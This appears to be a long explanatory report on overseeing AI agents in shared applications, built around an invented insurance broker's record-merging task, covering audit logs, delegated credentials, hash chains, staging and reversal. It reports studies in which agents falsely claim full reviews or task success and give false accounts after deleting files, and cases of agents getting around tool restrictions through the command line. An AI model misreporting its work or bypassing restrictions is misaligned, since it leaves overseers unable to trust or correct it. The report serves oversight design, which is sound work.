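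Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared agents' final reports with the recorded tool calls in thousands of real coding sessions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Omitting most actions may be reasonable, because a summary has to leave things out and many tool calls only read files. But reports covered no more of the work in sessions where a person later had to correct the agent. And the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it had done. At the broker, the agent's report would therefore be least reliable when a merge didn't go as intended.

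False claims are a more direct problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Models released since then may do better, and reviewing files is different from editing customer records.

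Agents also report changes that never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined tasks in simulated personal applications, where a database shows whether the agent made the change. Among agents that explicitly signalled when they had finished, 75.8% of failed tasks came with a claim of success.

Careful reading doesn't solve this. In the shopping cart case, the participant read the log but could only have found the missing item by checking the cart. A second language model may not help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that models used as judges treated confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model the tool calls, and it still accepted 37 of 63 claims that a human coder considered unsupported. A program that counts merged records doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't read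 the agent's claims.

The fourth premise is the hardest to meet. A list of tool calls doesn't show all their effects, because a single call can run a script that deletes thousands of files, as in the incident a developer reported in September. So the application has to record the changes to the data and keep the agent's changes separate from the clerk's. It can record that it sent a letter, but it can't observe every effect, such as whether the right person read the letter.

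Google's development tool Antigravity has agents produce "Artifacts", such as task lists, walkthroughs, screenshots and browser recordings, so that users don't have to scroll through tool calls (Google, 2025). Google is right that raw calls are tedious, as the Microsoft Research participants also found. But some Artifacts are better evidence than others. A task list is the agent's own account, whereas a screenshot of the cart would have shown two items. The agent may still choose which screen to capture, so a screenshot works better as support for a calculated summary than as a replacement for one.

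Anthropic's session screen shows a one-line summary and a status label in the same row. A small language model writes the summary from the session's own output, and the label shows the status of the proposed code change. When a task ends in such a change, Anthropic tells users to look at the label for the result.

### Purpose, and searches that found nothing

A record of changes leaves out much of what people want to know. It can show that the agent merged customers 4018 and 4771, but not why. It also doesn't show that 160 postcodes are still missing, because those records didn't change. In the Microsoft Research studies, participants particularly liked displays that listed the agent's assumptions and the information it couldn't find. One participant preferred the specification because the other two displays suggested confidence that had little basis.

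Part of this objection can be met if the harness records the agent's searches as well as its changes. The program could then report that the agent looked up 131 of the missing postcodes without finding a match and never looked up the other 29 (invented figures). The clerk can contact the customers whose postcodes had no match and ask the agent to look up the other 29. An agent's own report might describe all 160 as "not found". Smyth and colleagues observed this kind of error when agents claimed to have reviewed files they hadn't opened. But the record can't show whether a search was sensible. If the agent misspelled a street name, the program would still count the search as one without a match.

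The purpose of a change is harder to recover. The summary can quote the clerk's original instruction, which gives the general aim. The harness could also require the agent to give a short reason with each merge call, such as "same email address and date of birth". A program can then compare those details with the two records and flag any reason that doesn't match. It can't confirm that the stated reason led the agent to merge the records, or that the agent considered whether they belonged to a father and son with the same name.

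Some assumptions will therefore appear in the summary only if the agent mentions them. The summary should show them next to the calculated facts, under a heading such as "The agent's explanation", and list any contradiction between the two as an exception. For example, if the agent reports 122 merges but the server recorded 120, the clerk can ask which two are missing before starting on the sample.

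## Audit logs for shared applications

The clerk's summary is useful on the day of the job. If the elder R. Patel rings in March to ask why his car insurance is under his son's name, the broker has to find out which merge caused this, what carried it out and who allowed it. The audit log should contain the answers, as the lasting record of who did what, when and on whose authority.

Applications keep other records that look similar but leave out something the broker would need.

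| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Each step of the agent's run, with its searches and stated reasons | Changes made by people; developers often delete it within months |
| Performance monitoring | Response times, error rates and other totals | Individual changes |
| Version history | Earlier contents of each record | Often who approved a change; actions that alter no record, such as sending a letter |
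| Audit log | Each action, the parties responsible, the approval and the result | Most of the agent's intermediate steps |

Agno, which makes a toolkit for building agents, stores traces and audit logs separately. Its documentation says traces are typically kept for 30 to 120 days and audit logs for the lifetime of the product. A developer who combines them will either delete audit entries too early or pay to keep traces forever. Agno's audit log mainly covers actions that somebody approved, but a developer can also set it to record a tool's calls without requiring approval. The broker should record every change, because even one that needs no approval, such as an edit to a postcode, can send a letter to a stranger if it is wrong.

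### Who writes the log

The agent shouldn't write its own audit log, since agents often report work they haven't done. It also shouldn't be able to edit the log, even if nobody suspects it of bad intentions. In the incident a developer reported in September, the project's file history disappeared along with the files.

The harness and the application's server can each record part of what happens. The harness can log the agent's exact request, the clerk's answer and any refusal, while the server can log the resulting changes, including those made by database triggers, and any changes the clerk makes by hand. If the agent runs one script that alters 2,000 records, the harness has one call to log and the server has 2,000 changes. Both should write entries with a shared identifier so that an investigator can match them.

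The server should save each change and its log entry in one database transaction, so that a crash can't leave one without the other. It can then copy the entries to storage that the agent's credentials can't access. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, keeps the log on that machine and adds a row for every login attempt and every decision on a tool call.

A database transaction can't include sending a letter or making a payment, so the harness should write one log entry before such an action and another when the result arrives. If the second entry is missing, the outcome is unknown. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) similarly requires a log to distinguish a missing record from an action that never took place.

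### One entry, field by field

The server and harness could together produce this entry for the Patel merge. All the values are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 48213, 12 August 2026, 10:51:07 |
| Agent and version | Records agent 3.2, with the exact version of its language model |
| Acted for | Clerk 17 |
| Session | S-0932, which began at 10:02 |
| Operation and arguments | `merge_customers`: keep 4018, merge in 4771, keep the phone number from 4771 |
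| State before | Full copies of 4018 (version 12) and 4771 (version 5) |
| State after | 4018 (version 13); 4771 closed, with a pointer to 4018 |
| Approval | A-2207: clerk 17 allowed the merge at 10:50:41 |
| Result | Succeeded |
| Reversal handle | U-5520 |

The agent's version matters because the same version may have repeated a mistake elsewhere. If version 3.2 ignores missing dates of birth, the broker can list every merge by that version and check the records before other customers ring. The broker can use the session number to find the clerk's original instruction and the trace, if the trace still exists.

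The approval number should lead to a copy of what the approval screen showed, because a clerk who pressed "allow" after seeing two dates of birth made a different kind of mistake from one who saw only two customer numbers. The reversal handle identifies the saved copies and the operation a program would need to separate the records again.

Tallam would also record which policy rules produced the decision, so that a reviewer can apply them to the same request and check whether the decision is the same. Each entry identifies related entries, which lets an investigator notice when one is missing. To correct an entry, someone adds a new one that refers to it and leaves the original unchanged.

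Developers still have to choose most of these field names themselves. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity, provides the closest thing to a shared vocabulary. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for agent operations (a span is one timed step in a trace). In copies from April and May 2026, both this document and *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* had the status "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved both documents to a separate repository in June, and that this repository had no official release as of 21 August.

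The conventions include model operations, agent steps, MCP calls and the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model processes. Wang's list doesn't include approvals or the earlier contents of a record. Programs that follow an older version should keep using its names by default, so two tools may describe the same event differently. The broker could use the conventions for traces, but it should translate anything it copies into the audit log to its own fixed field names. Otherwise, an investigator in five years may have to work out which draft each entry followed.

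### When the agent uses the clerk's login

Under a shared login, the same morning might look like this (invented entries):

| Time | Account | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10:51:07 | Clerk 17 | Merged customers 4018 and 4771 |
| 10:51:09 | Clerk 17 | Changed the phone number of customer 2930 |

The agent made the first change and the clerk made the second, but nothing in the log distinguishes them. The broker might blame the clerk for the agent's merge, or believe the clerk who wrongly attributes their own error to the agent. The broker also can't measure the agent's error rate or reverse only the agent's changes. A long run of changes one second apart probably came from the agent, but the timing of a single merge is weak evidence of who made it.

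*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a technical standard for exchanging credentials, calls this arrangement impersonation, meaning that the agent has the clerk's rights and is "indistinguishable" from the clerk. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and uses some of the clerk's rights.

1. The clerk signs in and authorises the agent to edit and merge records.
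2. The harness sends the company's authorization server two tokens, which are digital proofs of identity. One identifies the clerk and the other identifies the agent.
3. The authorization server checks both and issues a new token that names both parties. The field `sub` (subject) contains the clerk, and `act` (actor) contains the agent.
4. The harness attaches the new token to each call.
5. The application's server verifies the token and copies both names into the log.

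The `act` field can also contain a chain, for example when the clerk's agent starts a second agent to look up postcodes. Tallam proposes that the last agent in a chain should have only the rights that every party before it also has:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose a clerk who can edit, merge and export records gives one agent the rights to edit and merge, and that agent gives a second agent only the right to edit. Each right also expires, and no agent can pass one on for longer than it holds it. The log should record the whole chain, because if it named only the second agent, nobody could trace that agent's edits back to the clerk.

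The existing standard, by Jones and colleagues, doesn't guarantee any of this. It allows authorization servers to issue a token that names both parties but doesn't require it, so a system can follow the standard and still have the agent impersonate the clerk.

Agents that work across companies face another problem because different kinds of token have no common way to identify the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one format for all of them, with the user in `sub`, the agent in `act`, and a label that can mark the actor as an AI agent. It is an individual's draft, not a standard, and the version filed in April was due to expire on 1 November. An earlier proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), would have let a user consent to a specific named agent, but it expired in February 2026. In July, *AI Agent Authorization Integration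 Framework* (Xue, 2026) proposed combining several extensions. The broker can use delegation within its own systems today, but an outside booking service may not be able to interpret its tokens.

Delegated tokens don't help if the agent clicks through pages in the clerk's open browser, because the server still receives the clerk's login. The agent needs a separate browser session with its own credential. A page that offers tools through WebMCP could label an agent's calls, but the server can't verify the label the way it can verify a signed token.

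### Hash chains

A person with access to the log's storage could alter an entry to hide a mistake. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a changed text gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same code under a modern function such as SHA-256. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash of each entry depends on the one before it:

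hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ n ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the content of entry n, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, and ‖ means joining the parts. The table shows a chain of three entries with short, invented hashes. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters.

| n | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added postcode to customer 2206 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Merged customers 4018 and 4771 | a41c | 7be0 |
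| 3 | Reformatted address of customer 3150 | 7be0 | 19d3 |

Suppose somebody changes 4771 to 4717 in entry 2. A program that recalculates the hash gets c552 instead of 7be0, so it reports a break at that entry. If the person also replaces 7be0 with c552, the previous hash stored in entry 3 no longer matches. They would have to update entry 3 as well, which changes its hash from 19d3 to, say, 5f08.

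Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a consistent chain. The broker can detect the change only if it has a copy of the hash 19d3 somewhere that person can't edit. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that blocks changes or a public log designed for this purpose. If the broker saves the latest hash once an hour and the agent makes one change per second, somebody could still rewrite up to 3,600 recent entries without detection.

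A bare chain also doesn't reveal the removal of its last entry. If somebody deletes the last of three entries, the first two still match. Tallam ran 2,000 trials that each deleted one entry at random. A bare chain detected 88.2% of the deletions, missing only those at the end of the log. Separately confirming the latest hash raised detection to 100%. The test logs must have been short for the last entry to account for 11.8% of deletions. In a log of 3,600 entries, a random deletion would almost never hit the last one, but a person hiding something they had just done would delete that entry first.

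Even an intact chain with outside copies proves only that the entries haven't changed since the broker saved the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes this as proof of existence and integrity, and notes that people still have to trust an organisation that runs its own log. If the harness recorded the wrong approver, the chain preserves that error. If the server never wrote an entry for an action, the action never received a number, so the numbering has no gap.

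### Actions missing from the log

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's files for a user, sometimes returned a file's contents without the audit log showing that it had accessed the file. A user could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by chance. Pistachio, a security company, discovered the problem in July 2025 while using the log to test one of its own products.

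Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, saying that Copilot's activity did produce an audit event, but one that didn't name the file. Either way, an investigator who searched for everyone who had opened a particular file would have missed access through Copilot.

Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database. On 14 August, it had told Pistachio that it didn't plan to inform customers. Pistachio objected that companies use these logs in investigations and lawsuits, and wouldn't know that earlier entries might be incomplete. The fix could correct only future entries. Pistachio also learned that another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

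A second case shows that a repaired log can fail again. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes tests that Datadog Security Labs ran in August 2025 on Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft's documentation said that the tool logged four types of administrative change, including changes to an agent's sign-in requirements, but Datadog found no log entries for them. Microsoft fixed all four by October, but in November Datadog found that entries for two were missing again. By January, entries for one of the two were appearing intermittently. In March 2026, Microsoft said that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

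Datadog found these gaps by performing each documented action and looking for the entry. The broker can do the same every night with a dummy customer, using every route a person or agent can take to reach a record. It can also compare the log with the data. If customer 4018 has gone from version 12 to version 14 but the log contains only one change, an entry is missing. This comparison works only for changes, because reading a record doesn't create a new version. Nightly tests therefore matter more for reads, the kind of action that wasn't logged in the Copilot case.

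### Volume, retention and privacy

A full log of changes takes little space. If each entry needs 4 kilobytes, the agent's 3,600 changes an hour produce 14.4 megabytes, or about 29 gigabytes over 250 eight-hour days. But agents usually read far more than they change. The table assumes ten reads per change and 20 kilobytes returned per read. All the inputs except the rate of changes are invented.

| What the broker records | Storage per year |
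|---|---|
| Every change, with the state before and after | 29 GB |
| Every read, with all the data returned | 1,440 GB |
| Every read, as a 200-byte line with no data | 14 GB |
| A random 1% of reads, with all the data returned | 14 GB |

Recording only a sample of reads saves a lot of storage and works well for detecting bulk copying. If an agent reads 200 customer records that it had no reason to open, a 1% sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. But if a customer asks who looked at a particular record, a single read has only a 1% chance of being in the sample. For customer data, the broker should therefore keep the short line for every read and the full contents for a sample. Together with the log of changes, this comes to about 58 gigabytes a year. Sampling alone is enough for harmless reads, such as checking a list of postcodes.

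Keeping the state before and after each change creates a privacy problem because the log becomes a second customer database, with old addresses and phone numbers that the broker may have deleted from the original. Few people should have access to the log, and the harness should remove passwords and other secrets before it writes an entry. Deleting whole old entries is a poor solution because it breaks the hash chain.

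*aiAuthZ* instead encrypts the sensitive contents and calculates each entry's hash from a hash of those contents, called a digest. After the retention period, a program erases the encrypted contents, marks the entry as redacted and adds another entry to record the redaction. The chain still verifies because the digest remains. In March 2031, the broker could still prove that the agent merged two customers in August 2026 and that clerk 17 approved it, but could no longer see the customers' addresses.

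A digest can reveal a short value. There are only about 40,000 possible dates of birth in the last 110 years, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. To prevent this, the server can add a random value to the contents before calculating the digest, then erase both together. Erasing the contents also removes the saved state that the reversal handle refers to, so the broker should consider how long reversal may be needed when choosing the retention period.

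### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these requirements. They now apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III.

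*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log must cover events that help people identify risks or major modifications and monitor the system after release. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. For other systems, it doesn't specify fields like those in the Patel entry or mention hash chains or any other protection against alteration.

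The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation required by financial services law. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists a similar duty for providers, the companies that supply the systems. Six months may be too short for an application like the broker's. If Patel complains in March about a merge from the previous August, a log kept for the minimum period would no longer contain it.

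Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 14, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to override or reverse that output or stop the system. These rules address approval fatigue only indirectly, since a trained person with the authority to refuse a request may still approve it without reading it.

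Many shared applications fall outside the high-risk class. An agent that tidies addresses for a broker in the EU would probably not be covered, but one that assessed customers' creditworthiness could be. For AI in regulated products, the EU's amendment also clarifies that a system intended only for convenience, automation or efficiency isn't a safety component. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

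## Holding changes for review before they take effect

With a good audit log, the broker can work out in March how the two customers named R. Patel were merged into one record, but by then colleagues have relied on that record for seven months. The application could instead have kept the merge out of the live records until the clerk had reviewed it.

Staging an agent's changes means holding them apart from the live data, and committing them makes them take effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a change as committed once it is either lasting or visible to outsiders, and the software can no longer undo it automatically. Until then, the agent can read its own staged changes and build on them. For example, after the agent merges two customer records, it sees one record, while everyone else at the broker still sees two.

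Several other techniques resemble staging. They differ most in what happens if the clerk never responds.

| Technique | What the agent's work produces | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | A finished change, held apart from the live records | The live records stay as they are |
| Dry run | A prediction of what a change would do | Nothing happens, because no change exists yet |
| Draft | Unfinished content, such as a letter that still needs a date | The draft stays unsent |
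| Delayed send | A finished message with a timer | The message goes out |
| Sandbox | Changes only to the records the agent can reach | Those changes are already in effect |

A dry run predicts what a change will do, and the prediction can be wrong, for instance because the program making it ignores a database trigger. Staging carries out the real operation on a copy of the database, so the reviewer sees an actual result. The developer has to stop the copy from sending anything. Otherwise, if a trigger emails customers whenever their address changes, a staged change could email a real customer.

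A delayed send leaves little time for review. Gmail gives users 30 seconds to undo a message (miclchen, *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*), but reviewers in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues needed 33.2 seconds for one decision.

### What 290 reports of damaged files have in common

The most detailed work on staging for agents is *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which presents a file system called YoloFS, named after "YOLO mode", slang for running an agent without approvals. Before building it, the researchers collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The table covers the 207 incidents and attacks, omitting cases where the answer is unknown.

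| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or corrupted files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Could the user recover? | Not fully 40%, with substantial effort 29%, easily 31% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on unaware 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |

People who quickly restore a file have little reason to post about it, so the 40% probably overstates how often such damage is permanent. The figures also don't measure how often agents damage files. This reporting bias is less likely to explain the finding about the agents' reactions. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately afterward stated that no problems had occurred. A harness that relies on the agent to report this kind of damage will miss most of it.

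Approval prompts often didn't help because they showed a command without its effects, a problem in 31 of the reports. One user saw a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In 77 reports, the agent could get around restrictions on particular tools through the command line, for example by reading a forbidden file with a different program. The researchers therefore put the controls in the file system, which handles every read and write regardless of the command behind it. In the broker's application, the server handles every read and write.

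### How YoloFS works

1. The harness runs each of the agent's commands inside YoloFS. When a command changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. To the agent, the change appears to have happened.
2. If a command tries to open a file that the user has marked "ask", YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. The user can answer once or set a rule for the future, and can revise the rule at any time. If no answer arrives in time, YoloFS refuses.
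3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot of the staged files and lists for the agent what the command changed.
4. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps so that the user can inspect them later.
5. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and any access that YoloFS blocked, then commits everything, discards everything or leaves it staged. The agent can't commit its own work.

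The permission rules in step 2 are needed because staging can't undo the reading of a secret. Suppose the agent builds a program that includes a malicious component, and the component tries to read the user's login key. YoloFS prompts the user about access to the key, which is much easier to judge than the build command a conventional prompt would have asked about.

The researchers tested YoloFS on eleven tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a "formatter" that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other one. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and reversed it in eight.

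In the remaining three cases, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of releasing software. A wrong merge at the broker would also look like part of the task, because the clerk asked for merges. The researchers count these three cases as correctable by the user, since the changes were still staged, but no user took part in the test. The projects were also tiny, with at most 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to notice.

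*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) provides some further evidence that agents benefit from seeing their own changes. On 57 file-editing tasks, three models scored 2.5 to 8.5 points higher when they could inspect a list of their edits before submitting their work.

A second YoloFS test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as moving a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 interruptions and completed every task, so staging isn't the only way to reduce them. The counts leave out the final review, and the test program always answered "allow", so the test doesn't show whether fewer interruptions mean less work for the user or better decisions.

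Moving approval to the commit can reduce interruptions much further. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) analysed 28,087 tool calls from 52 real coding sessions. Asking about every change would have interrupted the user on 53.3% of the calls, compared with 1.1% when the agent worked in a private copy and asked mainly at the commit.

### Staging customer records

A developer can give the agent a branch, a separate working copy of the database. According to *BranchBench* (2026), branches share as much unchanged data as possible, so the broker would need extra storage mainly for the records the agent alters. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five database systems on agents that create many branches, and none completed the benchmark. That is a problem for agents that try hundreds of alternatives, but the clerk's job needs only one branch.

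Alternatively, the application can save each proposed change in a list and show the agent the live records as they would look with its changes applied. Hua and colleagues' system uses such a list for documents and spreadsheets. Each entry records who proposed the change, which file it affects, the new content and a hash of the version it was based on. Reviewers see spreadsheet changes by row and cell.

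With either method, the clerk could review the morning's 3,600 changes in groups (all figures invented):

| Group | Changes | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses where only the format changed | 2,660 | Checks a sample, commits all |
| Addresses where a house number changed | 40 | Opens each one, commits 37 |
| New postcodes that match the town | 766 | Checks a sample, commits all |
| New postcodes that don't match the town | 14 | Rejects all |
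| Merges with matching dates of birth | 96 | Checks each pair, commits 95 |
| Merges with a missing date of birth | 15 | Leaves them staged and rings the customers |
| Merges with conflicting dates of birth | 9 | Rejects all |

The Patels' merge would be among the 15 with a missing date of birth, and their policies would stay where they belong while the clerk decided whether to approve it.

Committing only some of the changes is risky because later changes may depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent added a postcode to customer 4771 and then merged that customer with 4018 because the postcodes now matched. If the clerk rejects the postcode but commits the merge, the merge relies on a postcode the clerk rejected. The application should record which staged changes each later change relied on, so that when the clerk rejects one, it can hold back those that depend on it. YoloFS avoids this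 problem by treating a session as a single unit, whereas Hua and colleagues promote the accepted edits and keep the others staged.

The server should also make sure a crash can't leave a group half committed. In *Cordon*, the software first saves a list of everything it is about to change. After a crash, it compares the list with the files and either finishes the commit or reverses it.

### When a record changes while the agent's version waits

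The clerk keeps working while the agent's changes are staged, so some live records will no longer match the agent's copies. The version check described for single approvals can detect this if the server saves each record's version number when the agent first reads it. The table shows three invented customer records that the clerk edited in the meantime.

| Customer | Agent's starting copy | Live record at the commit | Agent's staged version |
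|---|---|---|---|
| 3150 | Version 7: 12 High St. | Version 8: 4 Mill Lane | 12 High Street |
| 2930 | Version 3: 9 Park Rd., phone ending 114 | Version 4: 9 Park Rd., phone ending 872 | 9 Park Road, phone ending 114 |
| 5077 | Version 2: Leeds, no postcode | Version 3: York, no postcode | Leeds, with a Leeds postcode |

A record can change while a proposed edit to it is waiting for review. Suppose an agent proposes tidying the address of customer 3150, working from version 7 of the record. The customer then moves house, and the new address is saved as version 8. Without a version check, committing the agent's edit would replace the new address with a tidier copy of the old one. To prevent this, the server compares the version numbers before committing and holds the edit back because they don't match.

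The clerk changed only customer 2930's phone number and the agent changed only the address, so the whole change doesn't need to be held back. A program can compare both versions with the original, field by field, and keep both edits. Zhao's system does this for lines in a file. In tests, it preserved edits that didn't overlap and caught all ten that did.

Customer 5077 is the most dangerous case, because a field-by-field comparison finds no conflict. The clerk changed the town and the agent added a postcode, so the combined record has a Leeds postcode for an address in York. Zhao also tested ten pairs of code edits that changed different lines but together broke the program. The system caught all ten by running checks on the combined result before the commit. The broker's server would need a similar check that each postcode matches its town.

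When the server holds back a change, the agent may be able to fix it. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) rejects an outdated edit and returns the current text and the changes made since the agent last read it. For customer 3150, the agent would find that "4 Mill Lane" is already in the right format and drop its edit.

Current models often avoid such conflicts on their own. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that command-line edits by three coding agents had no protection against overwriting somebody else's change. The other change still survived in all 99 valid runs with real models, because the agent reread the file or only added to the end. But rereading helps only while the agent is working, and at the broker the agent may have finished an hour before the clerk commits.

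A strict version check can also block actions unnecessarily, because any edit to a record changes its version, even a note about a phone call. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish a version conflict, where something has changed, from a decision conflict, where the change means the action is no longer justified. In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100. The refund is still valid if the limit falls to £90, but the software must block it if the limit falls to £50 or a colleague has already paid the refund.

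Their system saves the conditions behind each action and rechecks only those that a change affects. For a merge, the conditions might be that both dates of birth match and both accounts are open. The system gave the intended answer in all 210,000 runs, but these runs repeated 15 scripted cases, used rules written by developers and involved no language model. Listing every condition is the hard part. When the researchers removed the link to the one decisive condition in 10% of unsafe cases, the system let through about 10% of the unsafe cases.

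### Where staging stops working

Staging works only for systems that the application controls. In *Cordon*, messages and other outside actions wait in an "outbox" until the commit releases them, after which the software can't take them back. *TClone* (2026), a system that gives a person and an agent parallel copies of a desktop, doesn't commit, merge or roll back emails and payments. It relies on other measures for those, such as a restricted network or explicit approval.

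Holding a message can also mislead the agent. As miclchen points out, an agent that thinks it has sent an email may refer to it in a follow-up, although the recipient hasn't received it. The harness should therefore report the message as "waiting", not "sent".

Some tasks can't continue without a real answer from outside. For example, an agent may have to book a surveyor and then write to the customer with the date, but a staged booking has no confirmed date. Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services could offer versions of their data or that software could simulate their replies, but a simulated date may not be the one the surveyor offers. The agent would have to pause, get approval for the booking alone, and stage the rest of the work once the date is known.

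Staging also delays good changes. While a corrected address waits for the clerk, a colleague may post a letter to the old one or make the same correction by hand. A "change waiting" label on the live record would warn them. The longer the changes wait, the more of them will conflict with edits people make in the meantime. As an invented example, suppose the staged changes affect 3,600 of the 6,000 records. If people edit 20 records at random before the commit, about 12 of those will also have staged changes. If they edit 100, about 60 will. The clerk can reduce both the delay and the conflicts by committing the simple groups early.

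Large commits can also take too long for a person to review. YoloFS took only 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files, but at 33.2 seconds per decision, a person would need about 28 hours to check 3,000 changes. A user who commits everything after a glance has reviewed no more than one who approves every prompt unread.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people do this with large staged commits. The nearest evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed code changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and merged most of them without revision, as they did with people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review.

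Larger changes may make reviewers more cautious. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises work by Ehsani and colleagues, who found that projects merged larger agent changes less often. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of largely the same data reach opposite conclusions about size, depending on which agents and projects they include. Automated tests also catch some of what programmers overlook, but no test can establish that two customer records belong to the same person.

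The server can at least reject a commit that is obviously too large. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a cleanup command stayed within a folder the agent had permission to change but staged more deletions than the limit allowed, so the software discarded them all. At the broker, the server could accept thousands of address changes in one commit but no more than 20 merges (an invented limit), so that the clerk has to open the merges in small groups.

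## Reversing agent changes after they take effect

A clerk can commit an incorrect merge even after reviewing the staged version. Once the merge is live, colleagues rely on it and edit the records it changed. The broker then has to undo the agent's mistake without undoing the colleagues' work.

### Undo, rollback, restoration and compensation

Undo reverses one particular action, whereas rollback often returns a whole database to an earlier state. Restoration brings back selected data from a saved copy and leaves everything else unchanged. Compensation leaves the earlier action in place and offsets it.

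Suppose the agent makes three mistakes at 10:30. It deletes one customer's record, overwrites another's address, and sends a third a £60 refund.

| Method | Deleted customer | Overwritten address | Sent refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | The record returns if the application kept it | The old address returns if the application kept it | Impossible once the bank has paid |
| Rollback of the database to 10:00 | The record returns, but everyone's work since 10:00 disappears | The address returns, with the same loss | The refund disappears from the accounts, although the customer still has the money |
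| Restoration from a backup | Someone copies that record back | Someone copies that address back | There is nothing to copy back |
| Compensation | Someone enters the customer again, perhaps under a new number | Someone enters the right address as a new change | The broker asks for the £60 or adds it to the next premium |

Rolling back a mistaken refund makes the problem worse, because the accounts no longer match what happened. A compensating transaction keeps both the mistake and the correction on record and leaves later work in place. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the state the database would have reached without the mistake.

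Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever reverses the change must be able to write the old state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log with copies of earlier records meets only the first condition, and a refund fails the third.

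### Sagas

The standard method for compensating a task with several steps comes from *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which addressed a problem with long database transactions. A database usually locks the records in a transaction until it ends, so that other people can't change them halfway through. If the transaction takes hours or days, anyone else who needs those records has to wait.

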